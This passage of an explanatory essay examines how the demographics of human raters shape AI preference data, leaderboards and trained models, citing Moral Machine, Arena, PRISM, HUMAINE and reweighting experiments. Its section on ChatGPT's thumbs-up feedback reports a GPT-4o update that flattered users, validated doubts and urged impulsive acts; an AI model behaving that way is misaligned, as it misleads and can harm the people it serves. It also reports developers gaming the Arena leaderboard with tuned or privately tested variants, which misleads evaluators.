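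Randomisation lets the researchers separate the effect of each feature. Across millions of dilemmas, the young group was inside the car or crossing illegally about as often as the old group, so a difference in how often visitors spared them must come from age. Awad and colleagues measure each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one. Since every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47.

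The standard error on the age result is 0.0008, and Awad and colleagues left the error bars off their main chart because they would have been too narrow to matter. But they randomized only which dilemmas each visitor saw, not who visited.

### Who came to play

News of the site spread mostly by word of mouth, and also through the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. In October 2016 the researchers added an optional survey at the end of a session about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Their analysis uses 492,921 replies, while a reporting form attached to the paper gives 586,000 people aged 15 to 75. By either count, the demographics of at least three quarters of visitors are unknown.

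About 70% of those who replied were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Scientific American gives 18 as the most common age.

Awad and colleagues checked their results by comparing dilemmas that came early in a session with ones that came late, outcomes on the left of the screen with outcomes on the right, and phones with desktop computers. They also compared visitors who had clicked for a written description with those who had only looked at the cartoon. No preference changed direction in any of these comparisons. The effects were larger among visitors who had clicked for the description, so unclear drawings had probably made the preferences look weaker than they were.

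Most of that concerns how well the site measured its visitors' choices, but one check bears more closely on who the visitors were. The researchers repeated the analysis using only people who had filled in the survey, and the results had the same direction and order as in the full data. This gives some support for using the survey to describe visitors, but it doesn't show whether they resemble people who never visited, because everyone in the comparison had chosen to visit the site.

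The Moral Machine researchers also tried weighting their US responses. They divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared their respondents with a Census Bureau dataset of 15 million records. They had respondents in 280 of the cells, and the 20 empty ones covered less than 4% of the population. Weighting barely changed the strongest preferences, and only the slight preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

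Awad and colleagues don't claim that this settles the matter, since the participants in a cell may differ from everyone else in it. Retired women who play the game, for example, may not be typical of retired women. The researchers also had no similar analysis for the other 129 countries they compared.

They also argued that none of the six traits in the survey split people into opposing camps. Men and women both tended to spare women, for instance, though women did so more strongly. If every subgroup leans the same way, no reweighting can reverse the result. The argument works well for gender but is weaker for age, because "older" here meant the oldest quarter of respondents, and in a pool this young, that quarter might well start in the thirties. The site hardly reached the people with the most to lose from a rule that spares the young.

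### Is the sample informative anyway?

One defence of the sample is that a nationally representative survey is expensive even in one country, and Awad and colleagues wanted to test nine preferences at once in more than 200 places. They also think their sample is less biased than those in much of psychology and behavioural economics. Both points are fair, but they show only that the data were the best available, not that they were good enough to act on.

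Awad and colleagues also argue that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people who will buy driverless cars first. This changes the target population to early buyers. But driverless cars can also kill people who would never buy one, and the researchers themselves write that the wider public has to accept these cars on the roads.

Their best evidence is that the answers follow known differences between countries. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' moral choices differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. People from countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Random clicking would not produce such patterns, so the data contain information about culture. They are less informative about how much support a choice has in any country. If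 the site attracted the same kind of young man everywhere, and young men everywhere leaned the same way, every country's figures would shift together and the correlations would remain. The Facebook vaccination survey likewise ranked states by vaccination rate much more accurately than it estimated the rates themselves.

A rough calculation helps show which results could be due to differences in who took part. Suppose the world were evenly split on whether to spare the young or the old. The site would have recorded 74.5% for sparing the young only if people who favour the young were almost three times as likely to take part as people who favour the old, which seems unlikely. For the preference for staying on course, a 13% difference in the rate of taking part would be enough to produce the recorded result from an even split. That result is therefore weak evidence of what the world prefers,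 despite its tiny error bars.

To compute a worldwide average, researchers must also decide how much each country counts. Counting every visitor equally favours countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Canada. Counting every country equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, and weighting by population gives China and India the most. Awad and colleagues call each option justifiable and open to criticism. More data wouldn't settle the choice, because the disagreement is about what the average is for.

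Their own conclusion is cautious. They advise policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

### Letting the visitors vote

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers also worked on a bolder use of its data. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose that a car facing an unavoidable accident hold an instant election among simulated voters. The car would do this only after exhausting all technical ways of avoiding the accident and any legal rules about what to do.

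It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, or 14 per person on average.
2. Fit a separate model to each visitor. It describes an outcome by features such as the number of victims and their ages, and learns how much each feature matters to that person.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model of the whole group.
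4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to predict how the group would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

For the models they used the Thurstone–Mosteller formula, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x), to which the formula adds random noise with a bell-curve distribution and a variance of ½. The difference between two such noises has a variance of 1, so

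P(a over b) = Φ(μ(a) − μ(b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It plays the part that the logistic curve plays in Bradley–Terry.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the summary has this form, the outcome with the highest μ wins under the Borda count, the Copeland rule, plurality voting and most other familiar rules. The choice among these rules therefore doesn't change the winner in their system, though in general different rules can elect different winners. Their theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

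This is convenient, but it hides divisions among raters. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, the Borda count and the Copeland rule chose different winners because answer a split the raters into two groups. A summary model with one average value per outcome and the same random noise around each cannot represent two such groups. The third step therefore merges them, which is why the voting rules agree in the fourth step.

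Noothigattu and colleagues describe the winning outcome as the one that society, "as represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited in Step I", considers least catastrophic. Those voters are the people who found the website. Testing the system on their choices can show how well it predicts what visitors would choose, but not how well it represents the pedestrians it might hit, most of whom were not visitors.

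*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from describing people's preferences to automating decisions with them. Noothigattu and colleagues say openly that they took that step, and call it the starting point of their work. In Coyne's terms, their proposal gives authority to raters who supplied evidence. It would also have the car weigh things that some official bodies reject. Sparing the young was one of the visitors' three strongest preferences, but Awad and colleagues point out that a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in 2017.

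Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project similar to the one on driverless cars, in which Freedman and others asked 289 MTurk workers to compare eight types of kidney patient. Freedman's group used the answers to break ties when a kidney exchange could match the same number of patients in several ways. Noothigattu and colleagues object to how the project weights patients, arguing that if 90% of people would treat a young patient before an old one, that doesn't make the young patient's treatment nine times as valuable to society.

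### Voters on Arena

Voters on Arena, for a time called LMArena, judge real AI answers, but much less is publicly known about them than about the Moral Machine's participants. In a 2024 paper on the site, its founders reported about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. They gave no breakdown by age, gender or education, but expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. This self-selected group also writes the prompts.

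In 2025, critics focused on how developers used these votes. In April, Meta reached second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Arena disputed parts of the paper and replied that any developer may submit models, so submitting more of them isn't unfair to the others.

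In both episodes, developers competed for the approval of Arena's voters. The published figures are not enough to tell whether a model tuned to win there would please the general public, because that depends on how those voters differ from everyone else.

### ChatGPT users and the thumbs-up button

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it agreed with everything they said. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and that besides flattering users it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

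Part of the explanation was that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, OpenAI said in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The additional signal had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

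*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style but had given them no specific instructions about sycophancy. It had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. Users reacted positively, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

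OpenAI's account does not break down who pressed the feedback buttons, so it cannot show whether they were a representative group. The people who press thumbs-up may be the ones who most enjoy praise, and training may have passed their taste on to everybody else. The company had also changed several things at once. A news report, *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, quotes it as saying that efforts to "better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data" could each have contributed. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons, or from any particular group of people pressing them.

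The A/B tests point to a different explanation. If ordinary users also liked the new version when they tried it, a perfectly representative set of users pressing the feedback buttons might have produced the same result. The problem would then be asking people how they feel about an answer as soon as they read it. OpenAI seems to have favoured this view, because it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which doesn't change which users it listens to.

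To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical versions of the model, one on the thumbs data as they arrived and the other on the same data weighted to match its whole user base on certain traits. If both versions flattered people equally, differences between raters and the whole user base on those traits would not be the cause.

### From a mismatch to a changed rating

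A demographic record can show that a pool differs from the target population, but not that the difference changed any rating. For a single trait, the bias in a result is a product of two numbers:

bias = (share of the group in the pool − share in the population) × (group's preference rate − everyone else's)

College graduates made up 66% of the workers in the red-teaming pool but 33% of Americans, a gap of 33 percentage points. Suppose these workers compared two answers, and 70% of graduates but only 50% of other people prefer the first. The pool would then overstate support for that answer by 6.6 percentage points, which is the gap in graduate share (0.33) multiplied by the gap in preference (0.20). If graduates and non-graduates had the same preference, the mismatch would not distort the result on that question.

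Tables like those for InstructGPT and Anthropic's workers show who the raters were, but not how each group rated. Both companies kept their surveys anonymous, which protected the workers but prevents anyone from matching their demographic answers to their ratings. The Moral Machine experiment linked the two for visitors who filled in its survey, and found that women and men differed in how strongly they preferred to spare women.

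A match also doesn't prove that a pool is sound, because the formula covers only the recorded trait and, like weighting, assumes that participants are typical of their group. To find the second number, researchers must show the same answers to people from different groups and record who chose what, as in the later surveys PRISM and HUMAINE.

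## Surveys that compare the ratings of different groups

Studies have measured how preferences differ between groups of raters, but researchers disagree about how much the differences matter. Two large surveys of people chatting with AI systems found that the ranking of the systems depends on who is sampled. Other researchers have tried to predict individual ratings from traits such as age and gender, and most found that these traits help very little.

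### How the sample changes the ranking

The PRISM dataset links ratings of AI answers to a detailed survey of the people who gave them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. They collected the data in late 2023, so the 21 models people rated are long out of date, but the comparisons between groups of people are still useful.

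Participants first answered questions about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to stay under about 50 words, so that participants wouldn't favor answers just for being long.

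The UK and US samples each had at least 300 people and were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but both were somewhat skewed. In other countries, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies to keep the most active countries from dominating. The overall sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone spoke English.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models on the whole sample and then on parts of it. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants alone. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in the unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

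Some of these changes in rank must be due to chance. The researchers found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, and the top ten models were fairly close together. At most 900 participants came from outside the two census samples, spread over the rest of the world. The seven-place moves are also among the largest across nearly 150 combinations of model and region, so they probably exaggerate the typical difference.

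Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of a skewed pool more directly in a simulation in the same paper. They let a small group choose one model for everybody, the one the group rated highest on average, and then measured how well that model suited the US sample. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited people badly. A group of 100 men also served the whole sample worse than 100 people drawn from everyone. A group of 100 White participants seemed to do better for the population as a whole but left non-White participants worse off, a loss that average satisfaction alone would not reveal.

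No single model was most people's first choice, either. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, US participants chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. Even if a perfectly representative group had chosen one model for everyone, most people would have preferred a different one.

### Age divides raters more than politics or ethnicity

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a larger survey with newer models, in which 23,404 participants in the UK and the US compared 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Participants chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall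 and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Each AI model has a general strength θ and an adjustment d for each rater, which is the sum of separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A − d_B)/√3

and the chances of each result are

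P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν measures how readily people declare a tie. With ν at zero, this is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. If ν is 0.22 and two models are equally strong, each wins about 45% of the time and 10% of comparisons are ties. If the adjustments for one group raise η to 0.1, A wins about 49.5% of that group's comparisons and B about 40.5%.

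The method estimates how widely the adjustments vary for each trait, and pulls a group's adjustments towards zero when the group has supplied little data. This makes noise less likely to look like a difference in taste. For the final ranking, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census.

Raters differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

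The top of the overall ranking was much more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best-liked model, and it led the older groups in both countries. Petrova and colleagues report that it came first on all five measures, although their discussion puts a DeepSeek model first for communication style. Many models lower down were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in scores could move one of them several places. This affects the rankings for all three traits, so the contrast between age and the other two is more informative than the figure of 2.8.

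It is less clear that older and younger people want different things from the same answer. Participants chose their own topics, and PRISM found that older people talk to chatbots more about elections and travel. If Gemini is good at travel advice, it could rank higher among older raters even if people of all ages would judge a given travel answer alike. Kirk and colleagues partly controlled for this by balancing the types of conversation. The reason for the difference matters more to someone studying older people's values than to a developer choosing a model for them.

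HUMAINE also provides little evidence about safety. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, probably because ordinary conversations seldom test a model's ethics. The survey didn't divide people by gender or education either. The red-teaming pool described earlier differed from the US population most in education, so HUMAINE doesn't show how much that mismatch mattered.

The formula assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Conservative as on a Green. Petrova and colleagues checked this kind of assumption using tie rates. In the US, particular combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups. In the UK, the figure for combinations of politics and ethnicity was 50%, though some of these groups were tiny, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

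HUMAINE's three authors all work at Prolific, which recruited the raters. The company sells access to participants with chosen traits, so it benefits commercially if developers believe that demographics matter. The result may still be right. The authors released their data, and their method shrinks group differences. But the HUMAINE and PRISM surveys are not fully independent evidence, because PRISM also used Prolific, and its authors thank Andrew Gordon, who later co-wrote the HUMAINE paper, for expert advice.

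### How little group membership says about a person

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers and others, found almost no difference between groups. Its 550 raters judged 2,262 dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. In one, a manager who is terrified of layoffs wonders whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Ten raters judged each dilemma, choosing between an action that showed a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and one that did not.

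American and English raters each chose the assertive action 49% of the time, as did men and women. The largest gap between sizeable groups was in how often they chose the empathetic action, which people aged 18 to 34 did 47% of the time and older groups did 41% to 42% of the time. The researchers did not formally test these differences, and nearly all the raters were American or British.

These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences can cancel out. If older people favoured the empathetic action in family quarrels and younger people favoured it at work, both groups could still average 42%. Raters also disagreed on many of the dilemmas, so similar averages don't mean everyone thought alike.

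Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found wide disagreement within countries too. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, some of which leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction, so knowing someone's country would still leave much uncertainty about which answer they'd prefer.

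In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured what share of the variance in ten sets of ratings the raters' traits explained. They predicted each rating from what was known about the rater, while allowing each text its own average rating. Five of their results appear below, with voting for comparison.

| What people judged or chose | What researchers knew about them | Explained by traits | Explained by the text |
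|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is acceptable (volunteers from 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 51% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 57% |
| Toxicity of posts on several sites | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 72% | – |

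Together, the traits and the text left about a quarter to 70% of the variance unexplained across the ten datasets. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it ignores combinations of traits. But the same method did very well on votes, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the poor results on ratings.

Attempts to predict individual ratings from raters' demographic traits have had mixed results. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group, found no convincing improvement when information about raters' groups was added to a prediction model. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and politics also explained little. But *When the Majority is Wrong*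 (2023) reports that demographics reduced prediction error by 10%, and that adding survey answers about the raters brought the reduction to 22%.

Some of the group differences in earlier work may come from treating ratings as if each came from a different person. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens collected the Reddit and email ratings in the table from a US sample that matched the population on sex, age and race. They found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education. But the 13,036 ratings of Reddit comments left after data cleaning came from only 262 people. If a few of the older raters happen to be strict about everything, an analysis that treats their ratings as independent can mistake their strictness for an effect of age.

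*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the Reddit ratings along with three other datasets on harmful language, this time giving each rater a personal baseline. No rater trait had a clear effect of its own on the Reddit ratings or on those in a second dataset on hate speech. The remaining effects came mostly from the wording, and some came from combinations of wording and rater traits. For example, hateful words raised the ratings given by older people more than those given by younger people. Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative because it pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero. Their result shows that the evidence for simple group differences was weaker than it looked, but the differences may not be zero.

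### Why a small share of variance can still matter

Most of this evidence is consistent once we separate differences between group averages from differences among people within each group. Suppose two equally large groups compare the same pair of answers, and 60% of one group but only 40% of the other prefer the first answer. Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50%, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance of an evenly split choice is 0.25. Group membership therefore explains only 4% of the variance, even though the majority in each group prefers a different answer.

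For two equal groups and an evenly split choice, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between the groups. If traits explain 1% of the variance, the gap is 10 points, and if they explain 10%, it is about 32 points. The figures in the table don't convert this neatly, because they mostly come from rating scales and from several traits at once. But a skewed pool can still cause bias when demographics explain only 3% of the variance. In the earlier example, a gap of 20 points between graduates and everyone else produced a bias of 6.6 points.

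However, the invented groups in the section on sampling theory, which preferred the chatty answer 70% and 20% of the time, seem to differ more than most real groups do. Membership in those groups would explain 25% of the variance.

Regressions like Hu and Collier's can also miss differences that change direction from one text to another. The toxic tweets in the table come from a 2022 study by Sap and others, a well-known demonstration that raters' beliefs affect their judgements. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary, more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity ratings than other people did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. Averaging over both kinds of post would hide much of this difference. A toxicity filter trained on the more conservative raters' answers could still let through insults aimed at Black people while flagging posts in African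 American English.

*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, examined how much people agree about the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers had a diverse pool of US raters judge 350 conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 people. Each of them judged every conversation, so all groups saw the same texts. Some racial groups agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that "not all demographics play equal role" in perceptions of safety.

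The size of the gap between groups also depends on the question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles but only 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. Raters would probably show the same pattern, with a recipe dividing them less than an answer about abortion.

How much groups appear to differ also depends on the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the data can't show this difference if both candidate answers are secular. When the researchers sampled four answers from a typical model, in 60% to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none expressed the values associated with security. Some surveys may therefore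 have found only small differences between groups because the answers were so alike.

### What quotas can fix

A demographic quota sets how many raters must come from each group. If the share of graduates in a pool is twice that in the population, a quota on education removes the bias from graduates' different average preferences. The evidence so far suggests that quotas on age are worth using when ranking chatbots, but the correction may be small for many other traits and tasks.

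Quotas do much less to reduce the error caused by differences within groups. A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15.5 percentage points on an evenly split question. Making the sample match the population exactly on a trait that explains 4% of the variance would reduce this to 15.2, about the same as adding two more randomly chosen people. A pool of 40 with two members over 65 may satisfy a quota, but two people are too few to show what older people think.

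Attitudes often predict ratings better than demographics do. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed, the only rater traits with consistent effects of their own were views on the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it. Quotas on attitudes might therefore work better than quotas on demographics, but a developer can't set them for views like these because no census counts them. Maurer and colleagues suggest directing effort to particular texts instead, for example by having many women from different backgrounds judge slurs aimed at women.

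If developers filled the gaps by asking an AI model to answer as a member of a missing group, the simulated answers would exaggerate modest differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the models' simulated answers, compared with about 10% in real answers.

A pool that fills every quota with real people may still be unusual in ways the quotas don't cover. Quotas, like weights, work only if the people who joined the panel are typical of their groups. Everyone in PRISM and HUMAINE had joined Prolific and agreed to rate chatbots for about £9 an hour. In PRISM, 84% had already used a language model, at least indirectly, and only 10% were unfamiliar with them. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the incentives of English-speaking crowdworkers may not match those of wider populations.

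Calling a sample "representative" can hide the assumption that people on survey panels choose the same answers as other people with similar traits. PRISM uses the word for samples matched on age, ethnicity and gender. Zhang and colleagues call samples matched on those traits "balanced", and reserve "representative" for their YouGov samples, which also match on education and region. Their distinction is useful, but even the stricter matching doesn't test the assumption. Comparing PRISM with HUMAINE can't test it either, because both recruited through Prolific. To test it, researchers would need to give the same prompts and answers to a second sample, recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, and see whether its members chose differently from panel members of the same age, education and politics.

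## Training experiments and audits: what reaches the model

Differences between raters matter to users only if they change the trained model. A model learns broad patterns from its data, so a skewed pool of raters could change thousands of ratings and still leave the model much the same. To test whether the raters make a difference, some researchers change the pool, train again and compare the resulting models. Others take trained reward models and check whose opinions the scores match best.

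### Retraining on a skewed pool

The most tightly controlled of these experiments used partly invented raters. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, started with 3,000 English tweets. Each tweet had labels from 15 real people, who had said whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The researchers took 12 of the 15 labels, calculated the share p of people who found the tweet offensive, and then made up a population with two equally large types of rater:

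chance that type A calls the tweet offensive = max(p − β, 0)

chance that type B calls it offensive = min(p + β, 1)

The number β sets how far apart the two types are. If p is 60% and β is 0.2, type A raters call the tweet offensive 40% of the time and type B raters 80% of the time. The researchers tried six values of β from 0.05 to 0.30, so the gap between the types ran from 10 to 60 percentage points. For each value they simulated four sets of ratings:

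| Training set | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

The adjusted set uses their correction, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). PAIR calculates ordinary survey weights, rounds them to whole numbers and copies the ratings of under-represented raters that many times, so the developer doesn't have to change the training code. The copies add no information, and by Kish's formula the 12 ratings per tweet in the adjusted set have an effective sample size of about 8.

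Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flagged. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of people who called it offensive.

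For offensive language, both skewed sets produced worse calibration than the balanced set, and the difference grew with β. The adjusted set did about as well as the balanced set. F1 scores hardly differed among the four sets.

An accuracy score doesn't show the damage because it only counts answers on the wrong side of a cutoff. With nine type A ratings and three type B ratings, the average rating of a tweet is p − β/2, so at a β of 0.2 a typical tweet looks 10 points less offensive than it is. A tweet that 80% of people find offensive comes out at 70%, and one that 30% find offensive comes out at 20%. With a cutoff of 50%, the model still classifies both correctly, and only tweets that between 50% and 60% of people find offensive end up on the wrong side. But a website that hides tweets when the model's estimate exceeds 75% would leave up the tweet that 80% of people find offensive.

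Developers often test reward models by counting how often the answer that raters chose gets the higher score. Suppose 65% of the target population prefers answer A, but only 55% of a skewed pool of raters does. Answer A still gets the higher score, so the test doesn't detect the skew. But the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 0.62 to 0.20, so reinforcement learning will push the system towards A much less strongly.

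The repair didn't clearly work for hate speech, where only about 17% of the labels were positive. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of positive labels and the design of their simulation, and a small calculation supports their explanation. If 5% of people call a tweet hateful and β is 0.2, type A raters' chance of calling it hateful falls only to zero, while type B's rises to 25%. A balanced population then calls the tweet hateful 12.5% of the time, but the calibration measure still compares predictions with the original 5%. A pool with twice as many type A raters averages about 8%, so it looks better than the balanced one. This may be why the models trained on the other three sets beat the balanced one over much of the range of β. On 360 tweets that divided the original raters almost evenly, where neither type's chance could reach zero, the repair showed signs of helping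 with hate speech as well.

The experiment shows how an existing difference between raters affects a model. It can't show how well weighting works on real raters, because the researchers invented the types and knew which type each rater was. The simulated raters differed only by type, so weighting by type was bound to correct the average. A real developer knows people's age and education, which may have little to do with how they rate. The simulated differences were also mostly large. The smallest, a gap of 10 points, matches a trait that explains 1% of the variance, and at that gap the two skewed pools misjudge a tweet by only about 2 points.

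### A panel chosen by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used real raters and larger language models. Sortition means selection by lot, as in citizens' assemblies. The researchers applied it to PRISM, the survey of chatbot users that links ratings to people's backgrounds, and called the method Democratic Preference Optimization. In PRISM, 1,394 participants supplied usable comparisons.

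The method has four steps:

1. Set quotas. The target population was US adults, and the quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of Americans should get 18% to 22% of the seats.
2. Design a lottery. Many different panels can satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN gives each of them a probability, chosen so that the rater with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. Two raters with the same seven traits always have the same chance.
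3. Draw one panel and train only on its members' choices. Sana and colleagues call this the Hard Panel. It had 145 members, the largest number for which they could meet the quotas.
4. Alternatively, keep all 1,394 raters and weight each one by the chance of being drawn. This is the Soft Panel.

Suppose one group is due 29 seats and has 100 raters in the pool, so each rater has a 29% chance of getting a seat on average. If another group is due 58 seats and has 1,000 raters, each has a 5.8% chance. A rater from the smaller group would therefore count five times as much in the Soft Panel.

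The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel have the same expected loss. Let L be the average training loss on one rater's choices, and π that rater's chance of selection. The Hard Panel's loss is the mean of L over its 145 members. Each rater is on the panel in a fraction π of draws, so over many draws this loss averages to the sum of π × L over everyone in the pool, divided by 145, which is the Soft Panel's loss. Both schemes average within each rater first, so a rater who supplied 100 comparisons has no more influence than one who supplied 10.

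Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none previously trained as a chatbot. As two baselines, they trained the same models on all of the PRISM data, unweighted, and on data from the 230 people in PRISM's own US sample who had usable comparisons.

### The public's constitution

To judge the results, the researchers needed a record of what Americans want that did not come from PRISM's raters. They used a "constitution", a list of principles for how a chatbot should behave, from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024). About 1,000 US adults, recruited to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed rules online and voted on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, and the final constitution has 75 clauses.

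These 75 clauses are an unusually good standard for comparison because they come from a separate group of people who were asked directly about principles. They still don't purely reflect public opinion, since someone had to decide which of the 1,127 statements to keep and how to combine them. General principles also leave room for disagreement about which of two particular answers is better.

GPT-5.2, an AI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in total. Each Llama model answered all of them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times, shuffling them before each ranking. The scores below, from 0 to 4, are the average number of other models' answers that each model's answer beat.

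| Trained on | Raters | Comparisons | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. Among the largest models, the Hard Panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 62% of the time and the US-sample model's 58% of the time. The Soft Panel's answers beat the unweighted model's only 52% of the time.

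### What else could explain the Hard Panel's lead

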